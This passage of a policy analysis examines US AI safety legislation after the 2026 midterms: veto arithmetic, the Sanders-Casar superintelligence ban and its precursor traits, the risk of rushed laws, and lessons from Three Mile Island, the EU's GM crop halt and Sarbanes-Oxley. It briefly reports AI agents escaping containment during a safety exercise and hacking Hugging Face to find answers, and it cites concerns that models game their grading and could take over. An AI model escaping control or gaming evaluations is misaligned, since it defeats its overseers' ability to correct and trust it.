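In October, some Democrats feared that Republicans would push through their own bill after the election, while they still controlled Congress. Hashim and Irwin did not expect any of the proposals they listed to pass this year. From January, an override will need Democratic votes, and Democrats can ask for much stronger federal rules in return.

### The dispute among safety advocates

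Safety advocates who agree about the dangers of AI disagree about whether to join people who are angry about data centers. Krueger sees this anger as an opportunity, but wants to redirect it toward AI chips. He says a moratorium on data centers isn't enough, and proposes to stop making chips that can train AI and replace them with chips that only run approved models.

Masley would welcome the same people but objects to recruiting them with claims he considers false, such as the idea that each chatbot question uses a bottle of water. He argues that advocates are already asking the public to believe something strange about the future, and that people have less reason to trust them about catastrophe if they are careless about water. He also thinks that bad statistics attract supporters who don't check facts, and that some environmental critics make it harder to convince anybody that AI could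 become dangerously powerful by calling it a useless waste.

He adds that, as far as he knows, no AI safety group is spreading such claims. Séb Krier of Google DeepMind also worries about the alliance. Hashim and Irwin quote him as saying he was disappointed that parts of the AI policy world had become "so comfortable with populism".

AI safety advocates can honestly ally with people angry about costs, because some of those people's complaints are well supported. Advocates can cite the market monitor's estimate that data centers have added billions of dollars to PJM's capacity charges, but they should not present the 267 percent rise in wholesale prices as typical. Masley overstates the opposite case when he says people are consistently mistaken about how data centers affect local communities. People are often mistaken about water, but many households in PJM do pay more because of data centers.

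People who join a campaign to lower power bills may feel cheated if it produces a law on AI model testing, which would not lower their bills. The AI Policy Institute found that people were less likely to reject a data center if safety rules were attached to it. This suggests a possible bargain in which a state permits construction only if the developer accepts outside testing. But that would help companies build data centers, which many opponents want to stop.

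### What a divided government allows

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but Trump can veto their bills. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of the votes in each house. The morning after the election, Hashim thought Democrats might finish with 56 senators and as many as 261 House members. If they all voted together, they would need this many Republicans:

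| | Senate votes needed | Republicans needed | House votes needed | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill | 60 | 4 | 218 | 0 |
| Override a veto | 67 | 11 | 290 | 29 |

*What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the Associated Press had so far counted at least seven Republican Senate seats that changed hands. That would give Democrats at least 54 seats. With 54, they would need six Republican votes to pass a bill and 13 to override a veto.

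Four to six Republican senators seem open to supporting a moderate bill, given that Grassley and Hawley have sponsored AI bills. In the House, Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the Energy and Commerce Committee, supports a "kill switch" for models that escape control. Finding eleven or more senators willing to defy the president would be much harder, so a safety law probably needs Trump's signature.

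Trump's position has moved, though not far. In September he called warnings about AI safety a "hoax", and at the end of the month he signed a voluntary accord on frontier model safety with the heads of the largest AI companies. Hashim thinks the defeat could lead Trump to sign a law that was unthinkable a year ago, and expects Congress to pass one early in 2027 that is stronger than the FRONTIER Act. That forecast depends on Democrats agreeing among themselves, on Republicans joining them and on Trump, who often changes his mind.

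The companies may also prefer a safety law to the alternatives, because testing and reporting rules would cost them far less than a moratorium on nearly half of their planned data centers. If they expect Congress to act, they have a reason to support the safety law, and Trump would then be under less pressure to veto it.

Without the president's support, Democrats can still question AI executives under oath, block nominees in the Senate and bargain over spending bills. Slotkin's proposal includes a joint committee of both houses on AI safety, modeled on the one that oversaw atomic energy from 1946. Congress can create a joint committee by a concurrent resolution, which doesn't need the president's signature, although senators in the minority could try to block it. The committee could collect evidence and draft bills, but it could not make a developer pause a model.

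Members of Congress can also refuse to override state laws. Illinois, California and New York could then keep their rules for frontier developers even if Congress passed no law of its own, unless a court struck them down. Most leading American AI companies are based in California, so a law there can affect much of the industry.

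## The risk of a rushed crackdown

A Congress under pressure to act on AI could pass a careful safety law or a sweeping ban that it later regrets. People who dislike regulation tend to call any strict law rushed, so "rushed" needs a definition that doesn't depend on whether someone likes the law.

A crackdown is rushed if it has most of the following features. Its definitions are so broad that they cover systems its own sponsors want to leave alone. Lawmakers vote before outside engineers have had a month or two to review the final text. The law has no expiry date and no agency can adjust it, so only another act of Congress can fix a mistake. It passes within about six months of a shock.

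A rushed law doesn't have to be permanent. The USA PATRIOT Act, a broad law that widened police and surveillance powers, took effect 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and few members of Congress had time to read it. But many of its surveillance powers had expiry dates, which forced Congress to vote on them again.

### How anger could turn into a hasty law

Most Americans already oppose having a data center near them, but this has not yet produced a federal law. A sudden event could give many members of Congress the same reason to act in the same week. The law they passed would depend partly on which bills had already been drafted, because a month is too short to write a long one from scratch.

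Electricity bills could jump when the cap on PJM's capacity price ends after the auction for 2029/30. At the price estimated for 2028/29 without the cap, a household responsible for 3 kilowatts of peak demand would pay about $51 a month for capacity, instead of $30 with the cap. If supply is still that short when the cap ends, millions of households could see the increase at once.

A bill for that moment already exists. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced in March, would stop construction of new data centers until Congress passes a law protecting the public from AI's dangers. The halt would end only when a new law "expressly terminates the moratorium", according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. Since most bills need 60 votes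 in the Senate, 41 senators could keep the halt in force for years after everyone else wanted it to end.

A serious AI incident would more likely lead to a law about AI models. Sanders cited such an incident when he proposed banning superintelligence in September. More than a thousand OpenAI agents had escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). An incident that killed people or shut down hospitals would put much more pressure on Congress.

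The president's veto is the main obstacle to a hasty federal law. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Trump told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. But a shock could change his mind, and presidents can also act alone. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to demand reports from developers. Such an order could come within days of an incident, with even less review than a statute. The governors of New York and Texas likewise each held up large data centers without waiting for a vote.

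### What the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would do

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the bill on September 3 and unveiled it on September 23. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, defines this as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

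The word "match" makes the ban much wider than its name suggests. Superintelligence usually means AI far beyond human ability, but this definition would also cover a system about as good as people at a broad range of tasks. The summary doesn't specify which people, or how many tasks make a broad range.

The bill would also ban systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which it defines as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, and any one of them would make a system illegal. The first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Others include hacking into computers, helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. Nobody could develop,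 possess, fund or deploy such a system, even inside a company.

Finally, the bill would pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, with advice from a scientific and technical board. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it. The department would also work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence.

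Under the bill described in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), violators could go to prison for up to 20 years in some cases. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. Cappelletti considered it unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Its chances are better in the next Congress, but the president could still veto it.

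### Whether the bill would outlaw today's AI

Del Schlangen argues in Reason, a libertarian magazine, that the bill would make criminals of people who build or keep AI that already exists. The best evidence is the sponsors' press release, in which they said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. Both abilities are on the bill's list of banned traits. The criminal penalties would apply to people who broke the law recklessly as well as those who did so intentionally.

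Even without the sponsors' statement, the first trait would be hard to rule out. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, and that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research. If AI supplied more than half of an increase from 1 to 2, the rate without it would be below 1.5, so AI had sped up progress by at least a third. Whether a third counts as "greatly" is debatable, but as Reason points out, the bill also covers AI that can simply "automate" research.

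Casar has come closest to a reply. When he unveiled the bill, two months before Schlangen's article, he said it would not pause all AI systems and that he looked forward to "medical breakthroughs". This answers a complaint about the pause, which covers only advanced development, but not the complaint about precursors, because a separate rule bans possessing them. A drug company might have to give up a general-purpose model it uses if that model can also write AI code.

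A stronger defense is that the sponsors think the leading models are already dangerous, so they may well want a ban that reaches some of them. But a ban on possession would require a company to delete the models it has, whereas a pause would let it keep them while regulators write rules. Taken literally, the ban could also cover a university with a copy of a capable model that its developer released to the public. Prosecutors would probably leave the university alone, but its lawyers might not want to rely on that.

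Some people who favor strict rules also think the bill goes too far. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, supports a federal AI agency and is open to a temporary pause, possibly for several years. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposes a permanent ban that the United States adopts alone. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, credited the sponsors with taking the danger seriously but asked for "a more measured approach".

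The bill has the broad definitions of a rushed crackdown but lacks some of the other features. The pause is open to revision because it ends when the new department is ready, although a president who disliked the department could keep the pause in place by leaving the department unstaffed. The permanent bans have no similar provision for ending them. Outsiders have had more than two months to review the bill, and they have found real faults. If Congress fixed them, it could pass a strict law that wasn't rushed. The danger is that it would pass the September text unchanged after an incident.

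### A ban on AI that builds better AI

Casar now also wants a smaller bill. In an interview released on November 11, he said a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement (AI that designs and builds better AI) would be "a really important priority" in the new Congress and might win Republican votes. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, had planned a similar ban in September. According to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026), Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act would forbid self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist and would add criminal penalties.

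A narrower ban would not cover a model that can deceive people or help with hacking but isn't improving its successors. It would still need a good definition of recursive self-improvement. Asked how his ban would work, Casar pointed to the larger bill, which mentions the term only once and doesn't define it. AI developers already use AI to write code, find errors and plan experiments, so the law would have to draw a line somewhere between an engineer who accepts suggested code and a system that trains its successor with nobody watching.

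Legislators could draw the line at a particular activity, such as letting AI choose and run large training experiments without human approval. Inspectors could check compliance from a company's records. A ban on the "capacity" to automate research is much harder to obey, because a developer may discover what a model can do only after training it.

The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* considers automated AI research just as urgent, but proposes a joint committee to deal with it. This would bring more technical advice into a bill but delay it by some months.

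### Acting now or waiting for a better law

The argument against haste is that mistakes in a law are hard to remove. Companies, lawyers and officials organize their work around the law, and some come to depend on it. If the mistakes hurt enough people, Congress may repeal the whole law instead of fixing it, and members who voted for it would be slow to try again. A bad AI law could therefore leave people with less protection after five years than if Congress had waited.

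The argument against waiting is that there may not be five years. In November Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". As *Forbes Australia* reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026), he worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. Nobody could reverse a takeover, which is a reason to accept a clumsy law that Congress can correct later.

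Christiano's warning is an expert's judgment and not a measurement, and other experts expect much less danger. But even people who accept it can disagree about speed. Suppose the risk of a takeover is 10 percent a year for three years. A hasty law cuts it by 30 percent, and a careful law would cut it by half but takes longer to write. Adding up the yearly risks, which slightly overstates the total, gives:

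| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No law | 10% | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| Hasty law now | 7% | 7% | 7% | 21% |
| Hasty law, repealed after a year | 7% | 10% | 10% | 27% |
| Careful law after one year | 10% | 5% | 5% | 20% |
| Careful law after two years | 10% | 10% | 5% | 25% |

With these invented numbers, it is worth taking one year to draft the law, but not two, unless Congress would repeal the hasty law. The two camps mostly disagree about how large the danger is, how much worse a hasty law would be, and whether it would last. A third camp could reasonably want a narrow law with an expiry date immediately, then a careful one to replace it.

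### Nuclear regulation after Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident released little radiation, and most later studies found no clear effect on health, but it frightened the public. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stopped licensing new reactors for about a year. It then required better operator training, clearer control room instruments and evacuation plans, among many other changes. Congress wrote emergency planning into law in 1980.

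Critics of AI regulation often cite the aftermath of the Three Mile Island accident as a warning, because reactors became so expensive. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) found that American reactors finished after the accident cost between about $1,800 and $11,000 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars. Builders had to change designs during construction and paid interest during the delays. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost almost $6 billion and never sold power commercially, mainly because the county and state refused to take part in its evacuation plan. Local electricity customers paid for much of it.

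But the industry was in trouble before the accident. Lovering and colleagues found that costs nearly tripled between reactors begun in 1967 and those begun in 1972, counting only plants finished before 1979. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and only two in 1978, because electricity demand was growing more slowly and borrowing was expensive. So the new rules can account for only part of the decline.

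It is harder to say what the rules prevented. No American power reactor has melted down since, though there might not have been a second meltdown even without them. Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to around one by the mid-1990s. The political scientist Joseph Rees gives much of the credit to an inspection body that the industry itself set up in 1979. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), he explains that every company knew an accident at another company's plant could close its own.

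Regulation also harmed health. The economist Edson Severnini studied two nuclear plants in the Tennessee Valley that shut in 1985 after the NRC stepped up its inspections. Coal plants replaced the power, and average birth weight fell by about 134 grams in the most affected places.

Three Mile Island is a poor example of a rushed crackdown. The rules came soon after the accident, but a presidential commission first spent six months investigating the causes, and the NRC could revise its rules. In 1985 it began requiring a cost-benefit case for many of the changes it ordered at existing plants. The episode shows that even fairly careful regulation can be very expensive if it changes the requirements halfway through a project. Such changes should cost AI developers less, because altering a model is cheaper than rebuilding a reactor. But AI has no equivalent of the NRC, so Congress would be creating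 a regulator and giving it an emergency to handle at the same time.

### Europe's halt on genetically modified crops

The European Union's halt on new genetically modified (GM) crops fits the definition better. Its governments approved none between October 1998 and May 2004, but they did not pass a ban. In June 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labeling and tracing GM products.

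The shock that came before it had nothing to do with GM crops. In 1996 the British government admitted that people had probably died from eating beef infected with mad cow disease, after years of insisting it was safe. Pollack and Shaffer's *When Cooperation Fails* (2009) describes how such food scandals destroyed trust in regulators just as GM crops arrived. In the AI debate too, anger about one thing, such as power bills, can fall on whatever comes next.

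The halt did allow for revision, and by 2003 the EU had passed new rules on approval, labeling and tracing. But the end of the halt changed little for farmers. National governments kept blocking crops, and in 2015 the EU formally allowed them to ban the cultivation of even approved ones. European farmers grow only one GM crop commercially, an insect-resistant corn that the EU approved before the halt. In December 2025 negotiators agreed to ease the rules for many gene-edited plants.

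American officials estimated that their farmers were losing about $300 million a year in corn exports. *The impact of the EU regulatory constraint of transgenic crops on farm income* (Park et al., 2011) estimated that European farmers were giving up between €443 million and €929 million a year. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel ruled that the EU had unduly delayed approvals, but it didn't rule on whether the crops were safe.

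The halt seems to have prevented little harm to health. In *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found no good evidence that food from GM crops was riskier than other food. But it also found that weeds resistant to weedkiller had become a major problem on American farms that relied on GM crops, and Europe probably avoided some of that. Labels also gave shoppers a choice that many wanted.

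Europe's halt on GM crops is decent evidence that a temporary halt can become a lasting one. It is weaker evidence about repeal, because no backlash overturned the rules in two decades. The comparison with AI also fails in an important way, because Europe could wait while American farmers tested the crops, and any harm would mostly have stayed in American fields. But if one country stopped building advanced AI and another built a system that escaped control, both would suffer. A halt by one country would therefore protect it less from AI than Europe's halt protected it from GM crops, which is Marcus's objection to a ban by the United States alone. This weaker protection is also the best reason for the bill's section on international agreements, which the sponsors treat as less central than the domestic ban.

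### If AI investment collapses

A market fall could lead to new regulation, but perhaps not of AI. The crash of internet and telecom shares after 2000 exposed accounting fraud at companies such as Enron and WorldCom. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, about five weeks after WorldCom admitted its fraud, by 423 votes to 3 in the House and 99 to 0 in the Senate. The act tightened rules on auditors and executives but did little to regulate the internet. In *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005), the law professor Roberta Romano argues that Congress acted in a panic and adopted measures that research did not support. Congress later exempted small companies from one of the most expensive requirements but kept the rest of the law.

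An AI crash might follow the same course. Investors who had lost their savings would ask who knew what about the debt behind the data centers, and Congress would probably respond with disclosure rules for private lenders. Households might get angrier about electricity bills at first, because utilities would have lines to pay for and no data centers to use them, and PJM's customers would keep paying capacity prices set in earlier auctions. Bills could fall later, once demand forecasts came down, which would ease some of the anger.

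Fear of powerful AI would probably fade, because many people would conclude that the technology had been oversold. A senator who warned of superintelligence while AI companies were laying off half their staff would struggle to be taken seriously. Officials would also worry about the economy. Torsten Slok's estimate that AI investment has supplied about 65 percent of recent US growth implies that an economy growing at 2.5 percent would grow at only about 0.9 percent without it. AI spending adds to growth only while it is rising, so that contribution would disappear even if spending just leveled off. Governors whose states had electricians out of work might then compete for the data centers that voters had wanted to stop.

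However, a crash would also leave the industry with less money to fight regulation. Much of its donors' wealth is in AI shares, and companies short of cash may cut lobbying before they cut research. Demand for safety law would rise if prices fell because an AI system had done serious damage, but would more likely fade if they fell because of disappointing profits, which is what central bankers have been warning about.

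The danger from AI would fade more slowly than public fear of it. Existing models would still work, and bankrupt companies would sell their chips cheaply to any buyer. Regulators can now find most of the largest computing clusters by watching a few big companies. They would instead have to track many smaller buyers, some of them abroad, when few voters were asking them to.
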